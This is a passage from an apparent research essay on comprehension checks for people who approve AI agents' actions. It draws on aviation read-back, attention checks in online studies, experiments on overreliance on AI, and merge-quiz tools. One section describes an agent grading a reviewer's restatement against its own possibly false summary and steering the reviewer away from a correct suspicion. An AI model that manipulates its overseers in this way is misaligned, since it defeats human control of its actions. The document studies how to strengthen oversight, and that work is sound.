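
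A read-back can also be incomplete. Prinzo and colleagues found that pilots gave full read-backs more than 82% of the time in 2004, compared with 60% in an analysis from 1996. In the earlier data, only about 37% were full read-backs that also included the complete call sign, which identifies the aircraft. The call sign matters because if a pilot takes an instruction meant for a different aircraft, the read-back will match the instruction, and the call sign is the only part of it that could reveal the mistake. *Excess Words, Partial Readbacks Score High in Analysis of Pilot-ATC Communication Errors* (Koenig, 1997) reports that roughly half of the communications in a US government analysis had at least one error, though that count includes harmless ones such as unnecessary words.

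Hospitals also borrowed the practice of read-back. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (2004), Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues point to aviation as the model for laboratories that phone in urgent test results. The main US hospital accreditation body included reading back critical results in its safety goals the same year, according to Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement*.

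Read-back catches errors made in passing on a message, but not errors already in the message. Suppose a laboratory technician phones a ward to report a dangerously low potassium level of 2.6. If the nurse writes down 3.6 and reads it back, the technician corrects it. But if the 2.6 came from a tube with the wrong patient's name on it, the nurse reads back 2.6, the technician confirms it, and the ward treats a patient whose potassium is normal.

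### Repeating a false account

Teach-back also can't catch an error in the original message, although it requires more of the listener. A clinician who prescribes the wrong dose will hear that dose repeated and be satisfied. This seldom undermines teach-back in medicine, because the clinician usually knows the right answer, wants the patient to understand it, and has a pharmacist to catch some of the errors. An agent that explains its own action and then judges the reviewer's restatement may have none of these safeguards.

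| Procedure | Who judges the repetition, and against what | Error it can catch | Error it passes along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach-back | A clinician, against the intended treatment | The patient stops the old drug | A wrong prescription |
| Aviation read-back | A controller, against the altitude just assigned | The pilot heard 3,000 | An altitude that was unsafe to assign |
| Laboratory read-back | A technician, against the reported result | The nurse wrote 3.6 | A mislabeled sample |
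| Explain-back judged by the agent | The agent, against its own summary | The reviewer misread the summary | A false summary |

A reviewer who accurately paraphrased the agent's summary of the `plan_code` deletion would pass such a check, then approve the deletion and erase the pricing data for every invoice.

The correction step is probably the most valuable part of teach-back, but it can replace a reviewer's correct suspicion with a false belief. Suppose the reviewer says, "I think billing might use this column." An agent that follows the clinician's procedure would treat this unexpected answer as a possible misunderstanding by the reviewer, just as a clinician would with a patient. It would repeat that its search found no references, then ask again. The reviewer could then pass the check by agreeing with the agent, even if billing does use the column.

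The four-link model shows how much this limits the catch rate. If reviewers only restate the agent's account, then $q$, the chance that the question bears on the hazard, can't exceed the share of missed hazards that appear in the account. If that share were 30% (another invented number) and the other values stayed as before, the catch rate would rise from 13.6% to about 23%. Even if every reviewer understood the account perfectly, saw every hazard in it and always refused, the rate would reach only about 40%. Only information from outside the account can raise that limit, which is also why it matters who writes and grades the questions.

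Restating is still useful when the agent's account is accurate but the reviewer might misread it. Asking the reviewer to name the database would catch someone who mistook the live database for the test copy, much as a read-back catches a misheard altitude.

The aviation analogy is closer when the agent, not the person, repeats the message. A controller gives an instruction and then judges the pilot's version of it. With agents, the person gives the instruction, so the agent should restate it and the person should judge the restatement, since nobody knows better what they meant. Plan approval already works a little like this, and it suits the most common reason developers give for stepping in, that the agent has misunderstood the task. If someone asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals and the agent's plan mentions invoice rows, the person can see the mismatch. But an agent can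 restate "remove the unused columns" perfectly and still be wrong about which columns are unused, and the person who gave the instruction may not know either.

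## Attention and comprehension checks in online studies and crowdsourced work

Clinicians and air traffic controllers can hear mistakes when patients and pilots repeat instructions back, but researchers who collect answers online usually see only which boxes participants ticked. They have therefore added questions to surveys and paid tasks to check whether participants read the material, and some have measured whether those questions change what participants do next.

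### Paying for work that nobody watches

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, anyone can post a small online task with a price, and workers choose which tasks to take. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, paid workers 5 cents each time they rated the quality of a Wikipedia article. Because a rating is an opinion, nobody can tell from the number alone whether a worker read the article first or just clicked a number and moved on.

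A worker who cares only about hourly pay does better by faking the work as long as:

$$r < 1 - \frac{t_{\text{fake}}}{t_{\text{honest}}}$$

$r$ is the share of fake answers that the buyer detects and refuses to pay for, and the two $t$ values are how long a fake and an honest answer take. If an honest rating takes four minutes and a fake one takes one minute, faking pays better until the buyer rejects three-quarters of the fakes.

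Reviewers of agent actions are rarely paid per approval, but they want to get back to their own work. Suppose that investigating the `plan_code` deletion takes five minutes, copying an answer from the agent's summary takes five seconds, and a reviewer whose answer is rejected can simply try again. Copying would then be the faster way to pass a comprehension check unless the check rejected more than 98% of copied answers. Catching that many is hard, so it makes more sense to ask questions for which faking an answer takes as long as investigating.

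### Hidden instructions, factual questions and known answers

The best-known trap question comes from *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009). Participants are asked which sports they play and given a list to choose from, but a paragraph above the list tells them to ignore the question and click the title of the page. People who skim the paragraph choose their sports and fail. This kind of check is called an instructional manipulation check.

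A factual manipulation check is a question about the material itself. In one experiment by Oppenheimer and colleagues, participants imagined sitting on a hot beach while a companion offered to fetch a soda. Half read that the soda would come from a fancy resort and half that it would come from a run-down grocery store, and everyone named the most they would pay. A factual check would be a question about where the companion was going to buy the soda. Someone could pass the sports trap and still get this question wrong.

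A known-answer check is itself one of the tasks. A company that needs labels for 1,000 photographs could mix in 50 that its staff have already labeled, then use a worker's accuracy on those 50 to estimate their accuracy on the rest. Planting errors in work under review applies the same idea to reviewers. Surveys sometimes include a question with only one possible answer. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of asking people whether they have ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television.

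### How many people fail, and what removing them does

Failure rates differ between groups of respondents. Oppenheimer and colleagues gave a paper version of the sports trap to 87 students with no plans to study psychology, and 28.7% failed. Among 336 students who were considering psychology, 17.5% failed. A third group of 57 students also had no plans to study psychology but filled in the survey under supervision, and 14.0% of them failed. Supervision may have halved the failure rate, although the researchers recruited these groups separately.

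Failure rates also depend on how well the check is hidden. On a computer version, 46% of 213 participants at New York University failed. Only about 7% of more than 1,000 undergraduates failed a simpler check, which told them in two short sentences to click a small blue circle instead of a rating scale. A 46% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 46% of people ignored everything else they read.

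Removing the participants who failed the check changed the result of the soda experiment. Across all 213 participants, the seller had no detectable effect on the price they would pay. The 115 who passed would pay an average of $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the grocery store (p < 0.01), which matches earlier research. Those who failed showed no significant difference, and the variance of their prices was more than seven times as large. The check came after the pricing question, so it could not have influenced the prices. However, a direct test of whether the two groups reacted differently to the seller was not significant (p = 0.125), so the evidence for that difference is weaker than these results suggest.

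Researchers find exclusion attractive because it reduces the number of people they need to recruit. If 46% of participants never notice which seller they read about, the measured effect shrinks to 54% of its true size. The sample needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so a study that included everyone would need about 3.4 times as many people ($1/0.54^2$) as one in which everyone paid attention. If the study excluded inattentive participants, it would need to recruit only about 1.9 times as many ($1/0.54$).

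A researcher running an online study can discard a careless answer to a question about soda, but when a reviewer fails a comprehension check, someone still has to decide whether the agent should delete `plan_code`.

### How exclusion can mislead

People who pass a check may differ from people who fail it. Oppenheimer and colleagues found no differences in age or gender, but they studied students at one university. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014), in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, found that passing correlated with politically relevant characteristics, so a political survey that drops everyone who fails no longer represents the public. They recommend using several checks instead of one and reporting results at different levels of attention.

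Keeping all respondents regardless of attention also causes errors. Li (2022), working with Alvarez, Atkeson and Levin, found that ignoring attentiveness in an online survey gave a biased picture of political attitudes and behavior.

Excluding participants who fail a check can bias even a randomized experiment. According to *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks*, this may happen when the measured outcome affects how attentive people are. Trials of comprehension checks can be biased in a simpler way. Suppose half of all reviewers are careful and refuse 30% of harmful actions, while the other half are careless and refuse 5%. Researchers randomly give some of the reviewers a check that teaches them nothing, and only the careful ones pass. If the researchers exclude those who fail, the remaining reviewers in that group refuse 30% of harmful actions, compared with 17.5%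 in the group without the check, even though the check changed nobody's decisions.

Counting every reviewer assigned to the check, including those who failed it, avoids the error. Another solution is to measure attention in both groups before the experiment starts. *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias* proposes doing this with a mock vignette, a practice passage followed by factual questions.

### Questions that made workers open the article

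Kittur and colleagues used checks to change how people worked. In their first experiment, workers rated Wikipedia articles on several seven-point scales and wrote down what each article needed. The written comments were meant to show whether workers had read the article, but nearly half were useless. Some workers wrote "None", and one recommended more pictures for every article they rated.

For the second experiment, the researchers added questions whose answers they could verify. Before rating an article, workers had to count its references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords that summarized it. The pay was still 5 cents. The hourly figures in the table are calculated from the median times.

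| | Comment box only | Verifiable questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 58 | 124 |
| Ratings of the 14 articles | 210 | 277 |
| Written answers that looked invalid | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Pay per hour at the median time | $2.00 | $0.73 |
| Correlation with ratings by Wikipedia administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

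The fall in useless answers is too large to be due to chance. But the two percentages measure different things, because the researchers judged suggestions for improvement in the first experiment and keyword summaries in the second. The longer times are also ambiguous, because counting references takes time but doesn't require reading the article.

Agreement with the administrators, who were experienced Wikipedia editors, is the study's closest measure of decision quality. With only 14 articles, the rise from 0.50 to 0.66 could easily be due to chance. Each article also had more ratings in the second experiment (about 20 instead of 15), which would make the averages more reliable even if no one read more carefully.

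The larger problem is that workers could choose whether to take the task. In the first experiment, eight people had produced 73% of the suspicious responses. If workers like them saw the new questions and left for easier tasks, the quality would have improved even if no one changed how they read. Kittur and colleagues did not assign workers to the two versions at random, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from this kind of screening and how much came from the same people doing better work.

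A buyer of ratings may not care which it was, but the difference is crucial for approvals. The buyer can easily do without eight bad workers, but no company could replace 86% of its reviewers, which is about the share of testers who approved the dangerous command in Anthropic's controlled study. Reviewers can also leave, in effect, by turning on automatic approval.

Still, the design shows how to make faking slow. Workers had to open the article to count its images, and inventing six plausible keywords took about as much effort as finding six real ones. Kittur and colleagues considered the keyword question one of their most useful because answering it made workers process the content. They also thought that verifiable questions may have deterred faking by warning workers that someone would examine their answers.

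### Whether a trap makes people more careful afterwards

A trap question might improve later work by putting people on their guard. Hauser and Schwarz tested this in 2015 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of math puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The correct answer is 5 minutes, but many people say 100. Participants who completed an instructional manipulation check before the puzzles did better than those who completed it afterwards. A second experiment found a similar benefit for reasoning about probability.

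The benefit did not extend to ordinary survey questions. Hauser and colleagues gave 798 Mechanical Turk workers one survey and 397 another, with the trap question at either the beginning or the end. The surveys included 12 tests of known quirks in how people answer. In one test, 49% of workers said the government should make sure everyone has adequate housing when that option came first, but only 36% did when it came second. A more attentive person should be less swayed by the order, but answering the trap question beforehand did not reduce the effect. Only one of the 12 results appeared to depend on the trap question's position (p = 0.075), about as many as chance would produce.

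These analyses include only the roughly 93% of workers who passed the trap, so they provide little evidence about inattentive people, who had the most room to improve. Many of the workers may have passed because they had seen similar traps before.

Hauser and colleagues suggest that a trap makes people look for tricks, which helps with questions that seem tricky. An opinion about housing doesn't seem tricky, so the suspicion doesn't help there. If they are right, a trap would do little to help reviewers catch the `plan_code` deletion, which looks like routine cleanup. Where suspicion did carry over, it might also lead reviewers to refuse sound actions more often. None of these experiments asked people to tell harmful actions from sound ones, so they can't show whether a trap would raise $d'$.

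#### Forcing people to try again

The evidence conflicts most on whether inattentive people can be made attentive. In a second experiment with 144 participants, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the sports trap at the start and made anyone who failed try again until they passed. Fifty people failed the first time, of whom 35 passed on the second try and the last one passed on the fifth. Those 50 then responded to the soda scenario much as everyone else did, offering more at the resort ($3.23) than at the grocery store ($2.13; p < 0.005). Oppenheimer and colleagues concluded that an early trap can make careless participants diligent.

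*Can we turn shirkers into workers?* (Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, 2016) tested three ways of encouraging attention in three studies. All of them led more people to pass attention checks, but answers to the other survey questions were just as noisy as before, and some people quit the survey.

One possible explanation is that the effect is brief. The soda task came at the start of a session of about four minutes, and a reader who had just been caught skimming might stay careful for that long. Another is that chance or differences between samples contributed to Oppenheimer's result, because every participant in the second experiment faced the trap first, and the only comparison without an early trap comes from different people in the previous experiment. The 2016 studies deserve more weight on this question because they measured passing and the quality of later answers separately, and only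 passing improved. A company that tracked its reviewers' pass rates could see the same rise and wrongly conclude that they were making better decisions.

Clifford and Jerit (2015) found that warning people to read carefully can increase their attention, but they also found some evidence that such warnings lead certain people to give more socially desirable answers. A reviewer who expects someone to read their written justification might similarly write what sounds responsible.

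#### Asking about the material before the decision

Kane and Barabas (2019), in *No Harm in Checking*, repeated four published experiments to test whether asking a factual question affects people's decisions by drawing their attention to the facts. They placed the question either just before or just after the outcome they were measuring, and found little evidence that asking it first distorted the results. People were not noticeably worse at answering it afterwards, so Kane and Barabas recommend asking it then to avoid any risk of bias.

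This reassures researchers, who want to measure attention without altering it, but it is less encouraging for comprehension checks, which are only worth using if they change decisions. If a factual question had prompted inattentive people to reread the material, the experimental effects should have grown. But researchers normally use these questions to measure what people took in, so respondents may have had no reason or opportunity to reread, and a wrong answer did not stop them from continuing. A check that locked the approve button until the reviewer answered correctly would be a stronger intervention, closer to what Kittur and colleagues did.

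### Tying the question to the material

Kane and Barabas also found that passing a trap and passing a factual check were only weakly related. Someone who spots an instruction to click the title may still know little about the rest of the material. Even Oppenheimer and colleagues warn that a trap is less informative the less it resembles the questions around it.

In the `plan_code` case, a reviewer could obey a hidden instruction to type "read", or correctly name the table, and still delete the column without learning anything about billing.

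A question in the style of Kittur and colleagues, such as "Which programs have read `plan_code` in the past 60 days?", would direct the reviewer to a source that the agent did not write. The reviewer couldn't copy the answer from the summary, but could still ask another AI model to look it up. The approval system could check the answer against the database's query log instead of relying on the agent's account, and nobody would need to know in advance that billing was the hazard.

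If such a question covered only the past seven days, the correct answer would be "none" for most of the month, because the billing program reads the column on the first. A reviewer could open the log, answer correctly and become more confident in a mistaken approval. Even with the 60-day version, a reviewer could copy the program's name from the log without thinking about what the program does, just as a worker could count an article's references without reading it. Asking what the program uses the value for would serve the same purpose as Kittur's keywords, because the reviewer would have to find out that the value sets the price on every invoice.

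## Experiments in which people had to answer questions before accepting AI output

Unlike most surveys, experiments on AI advice give participants advice to accept or refuse. Because the researchers know which advice is wrong, they can count how often participants follow it. Some of these experiments make participants think or answer questions before deciding, so they resemble comprehension checks more closely than anything in consent forms or surveys does.

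### Making people think before they accept advice

Doctors were using cognitive forcing functions long before AI advice became common. Examples include checklists, a "diagnostic time-out" and a rule that the doctor must exclude an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested them on people using AI, with 199 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

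Some participants worked without AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The three forcing functions delayed the suggestion in different ways. In one design, people had to click a button to see it. In another, they gave their own answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image.

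| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Got both the removal and the replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing functions recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Overreliance in choosing the ingredient to replace fell by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003). For the full decision, including the replacement, it fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The researchers had excluded 49 participants who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, so these results come from people who were already paying some attention.

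Across all the questions, people with forcing functions were about as accurate as people who saw the advice immediately (57% and 56%, respectively, for the choice of ingredient). The advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and a rough calculation from these averages suggests that forcing functions lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right. The drop may be due to chance, but it would be expected if forcing functions made people more skeptical of both good and bad advice. People approving agent actions would then wrongly refuse more good actions as well as catch more bad ones.

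The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment did not show that making people commit to an answer works better than simply making them wait 30 seconds. The experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference. If a comprehension check makes reviewers pause for 30 seconds and they then catch more errors, the pause could be the reason.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the evidence for this is weak. On five-point scales, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.78 with immediate advice and 3.62 with forcing functions, and their trust in it at 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was significant. Participants did rate the forcing functions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but not as more difficult. The trade-off appears mostly as a correlation,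 in which people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. This may be because trusting people follow advice more often, whatever the design.

The benefit also depended on the user. When the AI's advice was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The rise among other people, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. Both groups improved about equally at the easier step of spotting the main source of carbohydrates. A demanding check might likewise do least for the reviewers most inclined to approve actions without much thought.

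### Questions in place of explanations

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested questions about the AI's reasoning, which none of those designs included. Its 204 participants judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some received no feedback, some received an explanation from the AI, and others received a question built from the same kind of information as the explanation.

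As an invented example, take the statement "The city hired more police and crime fell, so the police caused the fall." An AI could explain that one event following another doesn't prove that the first caused the second. Or it could leave the reader to work that out by asking, "If crime fell after the city hired more police, does it follow that the police caused it?"

In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who received questions were better at recognizing flawed statements than either of the other groups. They also wanted more information before making up their minds, which would be useful in the `plan_code` case.

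However, the AI in this experiment was always correct, so nobody could over-rely on a wrong answer. The questions also came from a system that had already found the flaw, which sets $q$, the chance that the question bears on the hazard, to 1 in the four-link model.

The result therefore applies best to choosing how a separate safety system should alert the reviewer to a possible problem. Asking about a flaw in logic may work better than pointing it out, because the reader can find the answer in the statement itself, but a reviewer can't deduce from a database command that a billing program exists.

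### Questions about an AI plan

The experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) was closer to agent approvals because its questions were about an AI system's plan. They recruited 214 people through Prolific and assigned them to four groups in rotation. The 60 people in the control group only clicked a "Proceed" button. Of the rest, 45 answered questions about the plan's assumptions, 50 answered what-if questions about a step failing or changing, and 59 answered both kinds.

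#### The tasks and the planted errors

In a session of about an hour, every participant reviewed the same AI responses to five writing tasks. GPT-4o had produced the responses in advance. Each had a numbered plan and a draft that followed it, and three of the plans contained a planted error.

| Task | Planted error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Library notice (a warm-up) | None |
| Report on user reviews of a productivity app | A step that plays up the positive reviews |
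| Persuasive essay on importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summary of a city council meeting for the mayor | No step for the follow-up items that the task requires |
| Short brief based on a news article | Irrelevant extra steps |

In the app task, many users had complained that notes failed to sync, reminders vanished and shared files crashed the program. The faulty step was "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements." The resulting draft described a "largely positive user experience" and mentioned only minor friction. It read well, and a product team that trusted it might not have fixed the syncing problem.

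Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready these were to use. They then answered their group's questions, rated readiness again and wrote feedback, which could earn them a bonus if it was good. The researchers checked the feedback against the planted errors. Accepting a faulty response counted as overreliance, so the overreliance rate is one minus the catch rate. Rejecting an error-free response counted as underreliance, which corresponds to a false refusal.

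People in the assumptions group had to choose at least one step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in writing it. They could pick from two suggested assumptions or type their own. For the faulty step in the app task, one suggestion was that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence, which matters most, and the other was that a balanced view is more persuasive. People in the what-if group named the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. They could answer "no impact."

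These questions had no right answers, and participants could continue no matter what they wrote. The experiment therefore tested reflection rather than comprehension. It had no pass rate, and it measured understanding only by asking participants how well they thought they understood the plan. Of the three outcomes that matter for a comprehension check, it measured only the decision.

The assumption questions also suited some errors better than others. For the faulty step in the app task, the two suggestions contrasted a one-sided report with a balanced one, which nearly named the problem, but a participant could meet the requirement by answering about a different step. For the council summary, the error was a missing step, and every question was about a step already in the plan. The `plan_code` deletion also involves a missing step, since the agent never planned to search the other repositories.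 Ghosh and colleagues did not design the study to compare types of error, so it can't show whether the questions helped people notice omissions.

#### What the questions changed

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a significant difference (p = 0.008). The reported effect size corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points. No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions group and the controls. The experiment thus gives some evidence that assumption questions work better than what-if questions, but no clear evidence that either works better than a "Proceed" button. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the assumption questions reduced overreliance.

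The assumption questions don't seem to have worked by making people suspicious of everything. Underreliance was lowest in the group that got these questions and highest among the controls, though those differences could be due to chance.

Even the significant result is less certain than its p-value suggests. The effect size and test statistic imply that the test treated 285 decisions as independent, but the decisions came from 95 people who each judged three faulty plans. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so these carry less information than 285 decisions from different people would.

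Dropouts may also have skewed the results. People were assigned in rotation, so the groups should have been nearly equal, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the least interested people left, those who remained would look better than a typical reviewer. The burden of the questions doesn't obviously explain the losses, though, because 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both kinds.

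Extra time probably does not explain the gap between the two kinds of question, because the what-if questions also took time and required a written answer. It could still explain any difference from the controls, who had no matching delay.

Answering both kinds of question did not significantly improve on answering either kind alone, but people who answered both rated the questions as more helpful than the other groups did. Ghosh and colleagues write that people found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumption questions, but the difference in ratings was not significant. In a separate study, 12 people each tried the assumption questions, the what-if questions and no questions. Six preferred the assumption questions and four preferred the what-if questions. One called the what-if questions "more mental work than I expected."

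According to those interviews, five of the 12 people had gone straight to the draft, and both kinds of question sent people back to the plan and often to the source document, which may be how the questions help. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. The assumption question led this person to a step where the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source. This is consistent with *From Review to Reuse*, where people who compared sources judged an agent's work more accurately.

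#### A model that contradicts the raw results

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of accuracy, which combines catching errors and accepting sound work. The model adjusts for the task, repeated judgments by the same person, and traits such as open-mindedness. The assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy of the four groups, but in the model its odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times those of the control group (95% interval 0.27 to 0.75). Taken literally, this estimate means the questions made people considerably worse at judging the AI's work.

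| Group | Rank in raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy as published | Adjusted accuracy if the outcome is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| Controls | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The published order is the exact reverse of the raw one, although the researchers describe the two as consistent. Their appendix codes a correct judgment as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, so 0.45 would mean that the questions made correct judgments less likely. Several details suggest that the model instead predicts incorrect judgments.

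The strongest sign that the model's outcome is backwards comes from the three tasks with planted errors. People were less accurate on these tasks in the raw results but more accurate in the model. Differences between participants can't explain that reversal, because everyone did all five tasks. The model also shows open-minded people as less accurate, which would be surprising unless the outcome is backwards. In one passage of the appendix, the researchers interpret the assumptions group's low figure as a lower likelihood of judging incorrectly.

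A reversed outcome is therefore the most likely explanation, though this is an inference and the paper does not acknowledge an error. If the outcome was reversed, the odds ratio becomes about 2.2 (interval 1.3 to 3.7), and the assumption questions did work better than no questions.

That figure isn't reliable either. The paper gives two p-values for the comparison between the assumptions group and the controls, 0.002 and 0.33, the second after a correction for multiple comparisons. Correcting for all six possible pairs of groups should raise 0.002 only to about 0.01, so at least one of the published values appears to be wrong. Without a reanalysis of the data, the study doesn't establish that the assumption questions helped or harmed people compared with no questions.

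### Having to justify a decision to someone

A written justification can have a reader, which the answers in these experiments lacked. Psychologists have studied accountability, the expectation of having to explain oneself, among people who supervise automated systems. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and automation bias* that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The errors included following wrong instructions from the aid and missing problems that it failed to report.

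Professional pilots responded differently. In a flight simulation study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias*, making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the experiment did not create that feeling, so the link may exist because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

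Pilots are already accountable for their decisions, so an experimenter's instruction that they will be held accountable may add little. The same could be true of a developer whose own database is at risk. Accountability might matter more for a reviewer who approves actions for another team and never hears about the consequences.

A smaller experiment suggests that accountability could help most when the automation is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors than those with the better one, unless they were held accountable for their decisions. Agents are usually right far more often than either aid was, so their reviewers have much less reason to stay alert.

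Just telling people to check is an even weaker defense. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simulated flight task in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an automated aid. They knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. The aid gave six instructions that those instruments contradicted.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
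|---|---|
| Students can verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Students must verify them | 3.31 |
| Students must verify them, and learn how people over-rely on such aids | 2.59 |

Only the last kind of training produced a significant improvement over the others. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor having a second crew member made a detectable difference. The word is much like a "Have you reviewed this?" box, because people can ignore it and still proceed. Requiring a second person to approve the `plan_code` deletion might also achieve little if both reviewers read only the agent's summary.

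None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to announce them. In an earlier experiment in the same report, students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 out of six unannounced events, while students who had never had one missed 0.18. The billing program poses the same kind of problem, one that the aid does not announce.

Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than training did. The NASA experiment doesn't contradict this, because people could ignore its label and so weren't forced to think. But the experiment does make a short lesson on overreliance a reasonable alternative to a comprehension check, since people only have to take the lesson once.

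### The missing trial

None of these experiments measures how comprehension checks affect how often people catch bad agent actions. Ghosh and colleagues came nearest, but their participants reviewed plans for documents, could not fail the questions and had nothing at stake beyond a bonus. Their paper also describes a 2025 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which learners reasoned through a programming problem step by step before they saw the AI's code. This worked better than other ways of keeping them engaged. But the method was meant to help beginners learn, and it may not help an experienced developer notice a dangerous command.

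A trial that could answer the question would randomly assign working developers to four groups. All would use the same agent in their normal work for several weeks, and only the riskiest prompts would differ between groups.

| Group | What happens at a risky prompt | What a better result in the question group would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | Nothing extra | The check as a whole helps |
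| Delay only | The approve button stays inactive for as long as a check usually takes | The benefit is more than a pause |
| Evidence only | The reviewer sees evidence from outside the agent's summary, such as a query log | Answering adds something to seeing the evidence |
| Question | The reviewer sees the same evidence and must answer a question about it correctly | n/a |

The delay-only group is essential because a plain wait performed comparably well in the carbohydrate experiment. The evidence-only group likewise matters because a reviewer who sees that a billing program reads `plan_code` every month may refuse the deletion without a quiz, and showing a log is less annoying than asking about it.

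The experimenters would plant the harmful actions, perhaps by having the system display a harmful command that would never run, as in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. Some planted actions should be obviously dangerous, and others should look routine until the reviewer examines something outside the prompt. Different people should choose the actions and write the questions, because question writers who already knew the hazards could aim their questions at them. A few planted actions should appear at prompts without a check, to test whether expecting questions makes people more careful in general. Developers would have to agree beforehand to see occasional simulated actions, which might make them more alert, but would do so in every group.

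The sample size needed depends on how much the check improves the catch rate. The table assumes a catch rate of 13.6% in the comparison group, as in Anthropic's study, and an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The last column also assumes that each reviewer's decisions are moderately correlated with each other (0.3).

| Catch rate with the check | Reviewers per group, one planted action each | Reviewers per group, eight planted actions each |
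|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 100 | about 40 |
| 20% | about 535 | about 210 |

At 200 prompts a day, eight planted actions in four weeks would make up 1 prompt in 500, which is rare enough to resemble real work. If the delay or the evidence also raised the catch rate, the differences between groups would be smaller and the trial would need more people.

A new experiment would need to last several weeks because the existing ones were short. The carbohydrate study took about 15 minutes and the plan study about an hour, and participants had no other work to do besides reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people don't easily switch from quick to careful thinking in the middle of a task, which is what a check on a permission prompt requires. Comparing the first week with the last would show whether the benefit lasts once the questions become familiar.

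The trial would have to measure passing, understanding and decisions separately. The check itself would provide the pass rates. To measure understanding, researchers could ask people in all four groups a new question about an action they had just approved or refused. They would have to ask rarely and only after the decision was final, because frequent questions would turn every group into a question group. To measure decisions, they would need the catch rate, the false refusal rate and the time each group spent on approvals.

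The analysis should also include developers who bypass the checks. For example, if a developer in the question group turns on automatic approval in the second week and lets a planted deletion through, that should count as a miss for the question group.

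## Merge quizzes, oral audits and planted errors

Developers have built comprehension checks without waiting for a trial to show that they work. Most of these tools act just before a pull request merges into the shared code base, so they can't stop a command the agent has already run.

### Quizzes that block a merge

dkamm's *PR Quiz* runs on GitHub, a website where teams store and review code. When a reviewer approves a pull request, the program sends the changed code to an OpenAI model, which writes multiple-choice questions about it. The reviewer answers them on a temporary web page, and the code can't merge until they pass. By default, they have ten minutes and three attempts.

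The program skips changes of fewer than 100 lines unless the team lowers that limit. This spares people from quizzes on trivial edits, but it would also exempt the `plan_code` deletion, which takes one line and a short rollback script.

Commit Comprehension Gate quizzes the developer who wrote the change instead of the reviewer. In *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, IslandBytes explains that Anthropic's Claude writes three questions about the logic of the change, and the program posts them as a comment on the pull request. The developer replies in the same thread and must answer all three correctly. A third tool, sphinx-ci, lets each team choose its own rules.

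| | PR Quiz | Commit Comprehension Gate | sphinx-ci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts when | A reviewer approves | Someone opens the pull request or adds to it | Someone types a command in a comment |
| Who answers | The reviewer | Only the author | The team's developers |
| Source of the questions | The changed code and comments on it | The changed code | The changed code |
| Pass mark | Not documented | 3 out of 3 | The team decides |
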